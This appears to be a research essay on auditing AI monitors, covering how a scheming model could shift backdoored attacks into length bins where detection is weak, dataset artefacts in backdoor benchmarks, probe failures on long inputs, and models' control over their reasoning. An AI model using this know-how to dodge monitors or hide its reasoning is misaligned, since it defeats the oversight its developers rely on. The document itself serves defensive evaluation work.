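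A team cannot rely on keeping its monitor secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes an existing measure called the price of opacity, which is the accuracy a learner loses when people have to estimate the classifier instead of seeing it.

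Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response, in which each agent responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, also doubt that agents play exact best responses or share one cost function. They assume only that a small change in the rule causes a small change in the data. Exact best response violates this assumption in the bin example. If medium-bin detection rises from 66% to 67%, undetected success there falls from 0.272 to 0.264, just below the 0.27 available in the short bin, so every attack moves to the short bin at once.

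A noisy adversary would spread its attacks over the bins that give it similar results. Suppose 40% of its attacks are short, 50% medium and 10% long. If it keeps the same mix, its undetected success is about 0.28 with the existing monitoring and 0.22 with C. C is therefore useful without F, and it seemed redundant only because the adversary was assumed to always use its best bin.

If the success and detection rates are right, the adversary's best result is still an upper limit on what a less skilful adversary can achieve. An auditor can therefore use it to decide whether a set of monitors is good enough, but should be more cautious about using it to discard a monitor. C's gain is exactly zero only if the adversary knows every detection rate and acts on small differences between them.

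## The case for changing the feature on purpose and measuring again

An audit on fixed data, a search for the worst mix and a model of the adversary's costs all start from the detection rates on recorded attacks. In the three-bin example, the auditor cannot tell from those rates whether overall detection falls to 33% or stays at 78.5% when the adversary moves most of its attacks to the short bin. The auditor can find out by shortening some of the long attacks and running the monitoring again.

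Statisticians call a deliberate change like this an intervention. It takes more work than reweighting because someone has to make and check the new attacks, but it is the only one of the four approaches that measures the within-bin effect.

### Shortening an attack and checking that it still works

The auditor takes a recorded attack and rewrites it so that the baseline feature falls in a different bin but the misbehaviour stays the same, for instance by shortening a long output. Someone then has to check that the new version is still an attack, since rewriting can delete the misbehaviour or stop it from working. The monitor scores the versions that pass this check, and the auditor computes the detection rate at the threshold in use.

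Write $B_i$ for the bin of attack $i$ in the recorded data, and let $c_i(b)$ be 1 if the monitor would catch that attack in bin $b$ and 0 if it would not. Two different rates then apply to short attacks:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,c_i(\text{short}) \mid B_i = \text{short}\,]}_{\text{short from the start}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,c_i(\text{short}) \mid B_i = \text{long}\,]}_{\text{long attacks made short}}$$

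Reweighting uses the rate on the left for both groups. Shortening long attacks gives an estimate of the rate on the right.

Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the 700 long attacks at random and shortens them, and 140 still work. The monitoring caught 126 of these 140 (90%) in their long form and catches 42 (30%) in their short form. Shortening the attacks therefore causes misses, but the monitoring still catches the shortened attacks three times as often as the recorded short ones. If it catches 30% of the 550 long attacks that become short, overall detection after movement is 44%. The 95% interval for 42 out of 140 is about 23% to 38%, which puts overall detection between 40% and 48% if the other rates hold. Before the test, the auditor could not rule out an overall detection rate of either 33% or 78.5%.

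The auditor should use the same 140 attacks for the long-form rate, because attacks that survive shortening may be easier or harder to catch than the rest.

Checking whether the attacks still work also gives the cost model a measured success rate, where before it used invented probabilities. Of the 200 attacks that the auditor shortened, 98 work and go undetected, so the rate of undetected success is 0.49. The earlier figures were 0.27 for short attacks and 0.32 for medium ones, so the adversary's best response would now be to use short attacks. A more skilful rewriter might keep more attacks working, in which case 0.49 is too low.

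### A rewrite changes more than the length

A language model asked to shorten a text and change nothing else will often make other changes too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In one test they added typing errors to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant. One review had a score of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference.

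They therefore compare the first rewrite with the second and leave the original out, since both rewrites have the same side effects. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Across the reward models they tested, the estimated effect of length was much larger when they compared long and short answers in recorded data than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing recorded answers. Monitors may behave differently from reward models, but the result shows that an association with length in recorded data can be very different from the effect of changing length.

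An auditor can do the same by shortening a long attack and then lengthening the result. If the monitor catches the lengthened version about as often as the original, rewriting probably had only small side effects. If it doesn't, it is fairer to compare the short version with the lengthened one.

Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of the attribute. Attacks may well break the first condition, because shortening removes material that lengthening may not restore. Even when both conditions hold for the scores, the auditor should compare average scores as well as detection rates, because a constant shift in score can change the detection rate a lot in a bin where many scores lie near the threshold and hardly at all in other bins.

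The auditor also needs to rewrite benign outputs in the same way. Otherwise the monitor might flag the rewritten attacks because of their form, and the auditor would mistake this for recognising misbehaviour. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of error in probes that separate harmful requests to a language model from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, so a test with only harmful requests in their original form would have made them look almost perfect. But when GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the requests. After GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.

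### Gemini probes on short and long inputs

The largest measured effect of length comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read what users send to the model, so the adversary is a user, but an auditor of the model's own outputs faces the same measurement problem.

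Kramár and colleagues split their data so that the tests would include conditions missing from training. They trained most of their probes on short inputs and multi-turn conversations, with harmful and benign examples of both. They chose each probe's threshold on short inputs alone. The tests added long inputs and red-teaming data, which are harmful requests altered to get past defences. The team made the long inputs by adding public code to short requests. The benign long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while short harmful requests had fewer than 10,000.

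| Probe | Harmful short inputs missed | Harmful long inputs missed | Benign short inputs flagged | Benign long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: linear, averaged over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Older: attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Newer: the team's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Newer: a variant called MultiMax | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

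The linear probe scores every token and takes the average. A harmful passage of 500 tokens makes up one part in 1,800 of a 900,000-token input, so its scores barely affect the average. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight but still averages over the whole input. The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the rest of the input can't lower it.

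On short inputs, the selected probe's miss rate on harmful requests is only 1.4 percentage points lower than the attention probe's. A team that audited the selected probe on short inputs alone would probably call it redundant. On long inputs the difference is 85 points. Reweighting the audit data could not have revealed this, because the data contained no long inputs.

MultiMax adds up the highest token scores. One version in the table caught every harmful long input, but it also flagged 82% of the benign long ones. If the test had left out long benign inputs, this version would have looked like the best probe in the table.

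The long and short sets contain different harmful requests, so some of the difference between lengths could come from the requests themselves. This is unlikely to explain much of the older probes' failure, since the newer designs missed fewer harmful requests in the long set than in the short one. The individual error rates have no confidence intervals, but miss rates of 88% and 99% leave little doubt that the older probes failed.

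Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques, which improved results on long inputs, do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. On red-teaming data that a language model wrote for the study, the selected probe missed 42% of harmful requests, compared with 43% for the attention probe and 48% for the linear probe. A second model had checked that the responses to these requests were harmful, so the misses are not just mislabeled harmless requests.

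### The monitors that an average hides

Length may not affect every monitor the same way. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked seven language models to detect when an assistant's answer leaked another customer's private data. A single transcript could not reveal a leak, because Xu drew the correct and leaked values at random from the same pool. Xu therefore also gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, and told them to block the answer if the two runs gave different values. On two-line exchanges, their mean balanced accuracy was 90.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases that a monitor lets through, so chance is 50%.

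Xu then varied the session length from 2 to 64 turns. The extra turns contained tool calls and their results, and Xu drew them independently of whether the answer was a leak. As sessions grew longer, five of the seven monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, while Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points. The mean across all seven fell smoothly, so someone looking only at the mean could think every monitor got slightly worse.

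Such losses are easy to miss in a mean over seven monitors. If two monitors lose 39 points each and the other five don't change, the mean falls by about 11 points. If the other five each gain 9 points instead, the mean falls by less than 5.

Xu describes the two failed monitors as nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and reports that nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A monitor that starts near 100% and loses 39 points still scores about 60%, so "barely" slightly overstates the drop. With only two failures among seven monitors, a warning sign would be hard to find even if one existed. But a team choosing a monitor has to test its own candidates at each length, because an average over monitors it won't use is little help.

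Monitors that saw only one transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. They could not do better than chance, so their similar scores across lengths are not evidence of robustness. An auditor who sees a monitor perform equally well in every length bin should first check whether it beats chance in any of them.

The sessions were synthetic, and the leaks were faults rather than deliberate misbehaviour. The monitors were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact losses may not apply to newer ones. Xu's work is weaker evidence of how often monitors differ this much than of whether they can.

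### Benign outputs in the long bin

Changing the length can also raise the scores of benign outputs. In *Paranoid Monitors*, an ICLR workshop paper, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make bank transfers for a user. They added unrelated email and file searches to build trajectories in six length bands, the longest above 50,000 tokens. Each trajectory with a violation had a benign partner that differed only in the violation. People reviewed a subset to confirm that the added searches had neither introduced nor removed a violation.

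The monitors were Claude models that rated each trajectory from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Yang and colleagues report that standard monitoring gave benign trajectories higher scores than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. They describe the difference in the longest band as close to zero, so the reversal may be small, but a monitor that scores both kinds the same is already useless there. A two-stage monitor, in which one model extracts the relevant facts and another judges them, still scored malicious trajectories more than 1.5 points higher than benign ones in that band for most kinds of violation.

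High scores on long benign outputs matter even if the adversary only writes short ones. When one threshold covers every output, the team has to raise it to keep the false-positive rate down, and the monitor then catches fewer short attacks.

Other things changed along with length in this test. For two of the four kinds of violation, the added material made up 10% or less of trajectories of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens but 47% in the next band up, and the mix of tools shifted sharply at the same point. The monitors began to fail at about that length, so the unusual mix may partly explain the failures. For a third kind, the gap collapsed even though the mix of tools barely changed with length, so length probably has some effect of its own. Testing with added material that keeps the original mix of tools would help separate the two explanations.

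### The experimenter's choice and the adversary's

One objection is that an auditor's short attacks are not the ones an adversary would choose. The auditor rewrites an existing attack to a different length, whereas a scheming policy can write short attacks from the start and use only those it expects to get through. If it does, the auditor's versions will be easier to catch, and the measured detection rate will be too high. The Gemini results are consistent with this objection, since the selected probe missed 3% of the long inputs that the team constructed and 42% of the requests written to get past defences.

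Older research on image classifiers offers some evidence about artificial changes, though it involved no adversary. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that robustness to artificial changes often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. But the two can match well in particular cases. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes, for example, that resistance to artificial blur predicts resistance to real blur very well. It also describes a way to choose artificial changes that predict natural robustness better than the existing test sets do, but concedes that nobody really knows when such a proxy works.

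Constructed data can also contain a new baseline feature that nobody intended. In an earlier version of Xu's test, with pairs of values written by hand, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could beat chance by preferring small numbers. Two language models had checked all 40 sets of values and found nothing wrong, and correcting the fault overturned three of Xu's findings. The author of a constructed test should run a redundancy audit on it before using it to audit anything else, with the obvious cheap features as baselines. (Where such signals come from, and how to check labels, is a subject of its own.)

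Defenders of constructed data can reply that it at least fills bins that recorded data leave empty. Before Kramár and colleagues built their long inputs, a team with only short data could not measure a detection rate for the long bin, and it had no data from a realistic adversary to use instead. A monitor's failure on constructed attacks is also good evidence against it, however artificial the attacks are, provided that they work and the monitored model could produce them. If an adversary can build better attacks than the experimenter, the monitor's true detection rate is even lower than the measured one.

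Passing this test doesn't give the team a lower limit on the monitor's catch rate. A monitor that catches 95% of the attacks an auditor shortened may still miss most of the attacks a scheming policy would write. The result shows only that the auditor's way of shortening attacks doesn't defeat the monitor.

Changing the feature and measuring again can still change a decision about whether a monitor is redundant. Monitor E, for instance, had no incremental value on the recorded data. Suppose the auditor shortens the long attacks, and the existing monitoring then catches 10% of them while E still catches 90%. The team would have direct evidence of an 80-point gain on those attacks and a good reason to keep E.

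## Does the baseline signal come from the attacks or from the dataset?

The four approaches differ first on why a feature such as length predicts misbehaviour. If an attack needs a long output to succeed, attacks will stay long however the model is monitored, and a team can keep using length as a signal. But length may predict attacks in a test set only because of how the set was built. The signal can then disappear or reverse in deployment, even if no adversary tries to change it.

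An audit on fixed data is much safer when the baseline signal comes from the attacks than when it comes from the dataset. A search for the worst mix of bins doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't account for why the attacks fall in particular bins. An auditor can also model how hard the feature is for the adversary to change, but the model is only as good as the auditor's knowledge of which case holds. Changing the feature on purpose is one way to find out.

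### A selection rule that reverses a baseline

Let $x$ be the value of a baseline feature, $s_1(x)$ the chance that an attack with that value ends up in the test set, and $s_0(x)$ the same chance for a benign output. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output in the test set is an attack are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid x, \text{in set})}{P(\text{benign} \mid x, \text{in set})} = \frac{P(\text{attack} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)} \times \frac{s_1(x)}{s_0(x)}$$

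The first factor on the right describes the outputs, and the second describes how people collected them. An auditor who has only the test set can measure only their product, so the feature can look like a good predictor even if attacks are equally common at every value of $x$.

The second factor explains the reversal mentioned earlier. A classifier that used only three facts about each problem scored 0.766 when Debsarkar and Nahata fitted it inside the test split (the part of the dataset reserved for testing), but 0.298 when they fitted it outside that split.

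The test split has one program per problem. For 892 of these problems, a language model had tried to write a backdoor. The split includes the backdoor as an attack if it worked, and a person's honest solution if it didn't. Only 172 backdoors worked, and they tended to be on problems with fewer test cases, where a program has less to pass. Attack problems averaged 21 test cases and honest ones 39, so a small number of test cases became a sign of an attack.

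Outside the test split, every problem that passed the dataset's filter had a working backdoor, so the honest examples had to come from problems the filter had removed, often because they had only two or three test cases. As a result, attack problems outside the split averaged 25 test cases and honest ones averaged 15. Every problem in the test split has at least four test cases. When Debsarkar and Nahata fitted the classifier only on problems outside the split that also had at least four, it scored 0.629. The same three facts about a problem can be a strong, weak or misleading baseline, depending on which honest programs the attacks are compared with.

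Some of this signal could remain in real use. If attacks succeed more often on problems with few test cases, a model that attacks only where it can succeed will favour those problems. Suppose half of 1,000 problems have few test cases and half have many, and attacks work on 30% of the problems with few and 10% of those with many. Under the dataset's rule, a score based only on the number of test cases gets an AUROC of 0.66. If the honest outputs come from all 1,000 problems instead, as they would in real use, it gets 0.63. Most of the signal in this example therefore comes from the attacks, and an auditor who models the attacker's trade-offs would be right to keep it. The 0.66 alone doesn't show how much of the signal the attacks account for.

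### Who wrote the two classes

People wrote the honest programs in this dataset and older language models wrote the backdoors, so the word-frequency classifier that scored 0.806 and beat 20 of 24 monitors may partly recognise authors. To test this, Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs of both kinds, then refitted the classifier on each combination of authors. These are the AUROCs on 99 problems:

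| | Backdoors by older models | Backdoors by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest programs by people | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| Honest programs by Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 0.749 |

Word frequencies partly reflect who wrote the honest programs. Replacing the human-written programs with Sonnet 5's raised the score against the same backdoors from 0.789 to 0.905. In use, one model writes both the attacks and the benign outputs, so any signal that depends on a difference between authors is absent even before the model changes its baseline features. Bins based on writing style would mostly sort this dataset by author, so the worst mix of those bins would reveal little about how the monitor performs in use.

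Authorship doesn't explain the whole signal, because the classifier still scored 0.749 when Sonnet 5 wrote both classes. The score fell to 0.693 when Sonnet 5 received nearly the same request for both kinds of program, so part of the remaining signal came from differences between the requests. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both classes under matched requests, the score was close to chance, at 0.539, but only 2 of its 562 backdoors worked. On the 99 problems, replacing Sonnet 5's working backdoors with its failed attempts lowered the score only from 0.751 to 0.745. The words might therefore reveal that a model was trying to misbehave, but they are little help in telling whether it succeeded.

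The Sonnet 5 monitor behaved differently from the classifier. Its AUROC rose only from 0.944 to 0.966 when honest programs written by Sonnet 5 replaced those written by people, about as much as it might change if the same programs were scored twice. Where Sonnet 5 wrote both classes, the monitor's decisions had almost no correlation with the classifier's (0.04). This monitor apparently doesn't use the shortcut that the dataset offers. Debsarkar and Nahata ran only two monitors and trained neither, so we don't yet know whether the 24 published monitors use it, and a monitor trained on this dataset could learn to.

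### Comments and the length of code

Removing comments weakened the baselines on the test split. The word-frequency classifier's AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.806, and that of a comment count fell from 0.696 to chance. Code length ranks 82.6% of the original pairs of programs correctly when the comments are left in, but it does no better than chance on the test split without comments, with an AUROC of 0.473. Those two code-length figures come from different procedures, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of comments.

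Before the comments were removed, 68.5% of the backdoored programs contained "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python, compared with 17.6% of the honest ones. Comments don't affect what a program does, so an attack doesn't need the extra length they add. That length comes from a habit of the older models.

Length can separate attacks from benign outputs even when the same models write both. The same three models wrote both classes in all five agentic settings that Debsarkar and Nahata examined, and character count separated the classes in four. A model that pursues a second task besides its assigned one may need extra steps, in which case length would be a lasting signal. However, Debsarkar and Nahata counted separation in either direction, because attacks can be longer than benign outputs in one task and shorter in another. This would not happen if misbehaviour always took more text.

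### When bad labels look like better attacks

Labeling errors can look like a change in the attacks. On the 99 problems, the Sonnet 5 monitor caught 77% of the older models' backdoors but only 37% of Sonnet 5's, so Sonnet 5's attacks seemed much harder to catch.

A backdoor had counted as working if its answer differed from an honest program's on one particular input, but nobody had checked that the problem allowed that input. Debsarkar and Nahata used Claude models to write a checker for each problem from its statement, and compared the backdoors' answers with those of most human solutions. These checks rejected 14 of the older models' backdoors and 40 of Sonnet 5's. The monitor had given Sonnet 5's rejected programs a median suspicion score of 5 out of 100, compared with 68 for the rest, so many of its apparent misses were programs that nobody had shown to do harm. On the 54 problems where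 both backdoors passed, the remaining gap was the 0.17 described earlier.

An auditor who shortened attacks without checking them could make the same mistake and blame length for misses caused by broken attacks. This kind of error had little effect when every monitor was scored against the same labels. In the standard test split, 24 of the 172 backdoors failed the checks, and removing them changed the published monitors' AUROCs by a median of 0.010.

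### Length as a detector of hallucinations

Research on hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models make, offers a second case where length is competitive with complex methods. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three standard sets. They then compared answer length with detectors that measure, for instance, the probability a model assigns to its own words or how much ten answers to one question differ in meaning.

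| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the words (perplexity) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Disagreement in meaning (semantic entropy) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Consistency of internal states (Eigenscore) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Length performs about as well as the complex detectors on Mistral's answers, but clearly worse than the best of them on Llama's. Much of some detectors' performance may come from length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

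These figures use labels from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with a reference. Earlier work often used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and labelled an answer as a hallucination if its overlap fell below a threshold. The choice of labels affects how well length appears to detect hallucinations. When Mistral answered without examples in its prompt, length alone averaged an AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.644 with GPT-4o-mini labels.

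The arithmetic of ROUGE-L explains why. The usual version is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of $n$ words contains it, these shares are $1/n$ and 1, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

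At the 0.3 threshold that Janiak and colleagues tested, a correct answer of six or more words is labelled a hallucination when the reference is a single word. In one of their examples, the reference is "1813" and a correct 12-word sentence that gives the year scores 0.15. For such questions, the label is close to a measure of answer length.

Janiak and colleagues also varied the instructions. When they asked for answers as brief as possible, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. When they asked for detailed answers, the averages differed by about 0.1%, so length no longer carried any information, even though accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. The detailed answers were very similar in length, perhaps partly because of a limit on output length. Still, changing the instructions was enough to remove the length signal. An audit on the brief answers would therefore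 have measured detectors against a baseline that doesn't work when users ask for detail.

It is unclear whether length causes hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues write in their main text that length appears to contribute, but argue in an appendix that it is a consequence of the model's reasoning and not a direct cause. Their experiment can't show which is right, because asking for detail changes the number of claims in an answer as well as its length.

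### A bias shared by the score and the label

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out when wrong labels favour one monitor over another. It studies scores that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but the mathematics also applies to attacks.

Write $A$ for a monitor's true AUROC, $\pi_1$ for the share of outputs labelled as attacks that really are attacks, and $\pi_0$ for the share of outputs labelled benign that really are benign. If the errors in the labels have nothing to do with the monitor's score, their result simplifies to

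$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (\pi_1 + \pi_0 - 1)\left(A - \tfrac12\right)$$

Every monitor's advantage over chance shrinks by the same factor, so the measured AUROCs are too low but their ranking does not change. With $\pi_1 = 0.90$ and $\pi_0 = 0.95$, the factor is 0.85, so a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.755 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.67.

The ranking can be wrong when the same feature affects both the score and the label. Suppose there are 100 short and 100 long outputs, with 50 attacks in each group. Length doesn't predict attacks, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the labeller mistakes 20 of the long benign outputs for attacks and 20 of the short attacks for benign outputs. The labelled attacks are then 70 long and 30 short, the labelled benign outputs are 30 long and 70 short, and length gets an AUROC of 0.70. A monitor that looks for misbehaviour, with a true AUROC of 0.75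 and scores unaffected by length, gets only 0.65 on the same labels, so the labelling errors cause it to rank below length.

Stratifying by length corrects the ranking, since within either bin length scores 0.5 and the monitor about 0.68. But this works only for features the auditor thought of. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could have the same effect as length when a language model does the labelling, and they warn against using one model both to label outputs and to score them. Reweighting the bins or modelling how hard the features are for the adversary to change doesn't help with this kind of bias, because both methods start from the labels.

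They found the effect in practice. Using four models and four sets of questions, they compared eight kinds of score under seven ways of labelling answers. Length did well under labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models judged the answers. Four people also rated each of 450 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86 and with a prompted language-model judge at 0.80 to 0.85. Their agreement with labels from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, was about 0.2 when the threshold was 0.3, and no more than chance when it was 0.5, a value that several earlier papers had used.

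Under better labels, length remains competitive for Mistral in Janiak and colleagues' results but ranks last in Santilli and colleagues' results. The instructions may explain the difference, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one short but complete sentence, which leaves less room for lengths to vary.

### A monitor that length could not replace

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) report a case in which length was a weak baseline. Their monitor estimates the quality of a model's answers. At each step of an answer, it computes the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. A small classifier then makes a prediction from a summary of that uncertainty across the answer.

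They tested it on 1,300 turns of conversation based on real users' prompts, in 11 categories such as creative writing. A language model had rated each answer from 1 to 10. For each category in turn, they trained the monitor on the other ten and predicted the average rating. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual averages for the four models where the monitor worked:

| Model | Monitor | Length alone | Monitor and length |
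|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Length added almost nothing to the monitor, even though raters of this kind are known to favour long answers. For the other five models, the monitor's correlation was indistinguishable from zero, so the monitor had little signal for length to replace.

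This supports the case for auditing on fixed data, because it shows that a monitor can pass a comparison with length as well as fail one. But the support is limited, because these are correlations over 11 category averages, not AUROCs on attacks, and 11 points leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.27 to 0.93, so for Llama the monitor may be no better than length.

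By contrast, on a set of mathematics problems in the same work, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro added up how improbable each token in an answer was. For the model GPT-OSS 20B, this total separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but the average per token (the total divided by the length) scored only 0.413. Most of the total's signal therefore probably came from length. On the conversations, totals of this kind predicted ratings poorly. A score that is nearly redundant with length on one dataset can behave quite differently on another, so a finding of redundancy shouldn't be assumed to hold on other datasets.

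### Finding the source of a signal

An easy way to begin is to replace one class at a time, as Debsarkar and Nahata did with authors. A team can swap the benign outputs for its own users' ordinary traffic without creating new attacks. If length's AUROC then drops to chance, the signal depended on the old benign outputs.

A stricter experiment removes the differences that data collection introduced. One model writes both the attacks and the benign outputs, for the same tasks and under the same instructions about length. The team picks the tasks before it knows which attacks will work and keeps the benign outputs for every task. It also checks that the attacks work. With 100 outputs in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.04, so the team could tell 0.6 from 0.5 but not 0.55 from 0.5.

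If length then scores about 0.5, its earlier success came from the dataset. The team should retest any monitor that looked redundant beside length and drop any that merely tracks it. If length still predicts attacks, the attacks may need the extra length, or the model may just write more when it misbehaves. The team can distinguish these explanations by asking for attacks again under a length limit and counting how many succeed.

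Suppose 80% of attacks work without a length limit and 5% work when limited to the length of a typical benign output. Length is then a lasting signal for this model and this kind of attack. Auditing on the recorded mix is reasonable, a cost model would give nearly the same answer, and judging by the short bin alone would be too pessimistic. If 75% still work under the limit, the model wrote long attacks only out of habit, and the recorded mix is a poor guide to what an adversary would do. The 5% result is weaker evidence than the 75% result, because short attacks may fail only because the model lacks skill, and a more capable model might succeed with them.

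The team can't apply anything like a length limit to a feature that users control, such as the number of test cases. It can instead have the model attempt an attack on every problem and compare success rates between problems with few and many test cases. A large difference would mean that the feature limits where attacks can succeed, regardless of how the selection rule affected the original labels.

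## How easily can a language model change these features?

The four approaches also differ in how capable they assume the adversary is. Moving attacks between bins helps an adversary only if it can change the baseline feature, can still achieve its aim afterwards, and has some idea which bins are weak. Judging the monitoring by its worst bin is not too pessimistic for a model that has all three abilities. If a model lacks one of them, it won't steer its attacks into the weak bins, and the recorded mix is a safer guide.

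Most of the evidence on changing features comes from simple tests in which researchers tell a model to change something about its text and count how often it complies.

### Control over written reasoning

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) introduced CoT-Control, a test suite that measures whether a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Controllability is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to reason without using a certain word, write only in lower case, or add a given word to every sentence.

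Across 13 models, compliance with instructions ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had understood the task.

Larger models complied somewhat more often, though the effect tapered off. Compliance was lower when models reasoned for longer or worked on harder problems. It also fell with more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One small open-weight model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten during this training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring reasoning.

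These scores may understate what the models could do. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that some models nearly always begin their reasoning with the same word. Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as its first word, and 99.40% when the prompt contains an instruction about the reasoning. A model told to reason in capitals therefore usually fails at the first word. For four constraints of this kind, about 98% of failed responses broke the rule at the first token. These failures are weak evidence of how well a model can control the rest of its reasoning, and a model can write less without changing its first word.

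A small amount of training also weakens the limit. In a research note for METR, which evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open-weight models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average compliance on CoT-Control, which uses mostly different instructions from the training examples, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

### Tests of length and topic

The constraints that OpenAI describes do not include length. They include topic in a sense, because one is an instruction to think about anything except the question. That instruction changes the topic of the model's reasoning, but the user still sets the topic of the task.

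How well a model follows other constraints is a poor guide to how well it can control the length of its reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues compared eight constraints across twelve models. Models that were good at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be good at other tasks of that kind, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. But the average correlation between performance on those tasks and on tasks that required leaving things out was −0.29. With only twelve models these figures are rough, but they don't support inferring that a model that fails to write in capitals will also fail to write briefly.

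*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models limit the length of their reasoning when told to. It gave six open-weight models 300 questions, each with one of six instructions about the reasoning. For 53 questions, the instruction was a word limit, set at the 20th percentile of the lengths that a model produced without any instruction. If an auditor sorted responses into five equal-sized bins by reasoning length, a model that obeyed the limit would move its responses into the shortest bin. A model that ignored the limit would still comply about 20% of the time by chance.

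That interpretation holds for only one of the six models. The benchmark's limits all come from GPT-OSS-120B, which typically has the shortest reasoning. For a model that reasons at greater length, the limit may be far below the shortest fifth of its own reasoning traces, so failing to meet the limit doesn't show that the model couldn't have reached that fifth.

After Kwon and colleagues lightly trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples, its average compliance with the six instructions rose from 11% to 27%, but its compliance with the word limit fell. Nishimura-Gasparian also found that compliance fell for two instructions: the word limit and the instruction to think about something else. These two are the closest to the features an auditor would use to define bins.

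I wouldn't conclude from this that length is especially hard to control, because 28% of the word-limit examples in Kwon and colleagues' training data exceeded their own limit. After the model was trained on 715 more examples, its compliance with the limit rose to 38%, higher than before any training. Accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%. Brevity may not be the cause, since Kwon and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting and the accuracy figure covers all six instructions.

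### Outputs are easier to change than reasoning

Kwon and colleagues also asked the same models to reason in the visible response and follow the instructions there. Average compliance was 57.3%, compared with 15.6% in the hidden reasoning. The model with the highest compliance in the visible response reached 78.7% there and 25.0% in its hidden reasoning.

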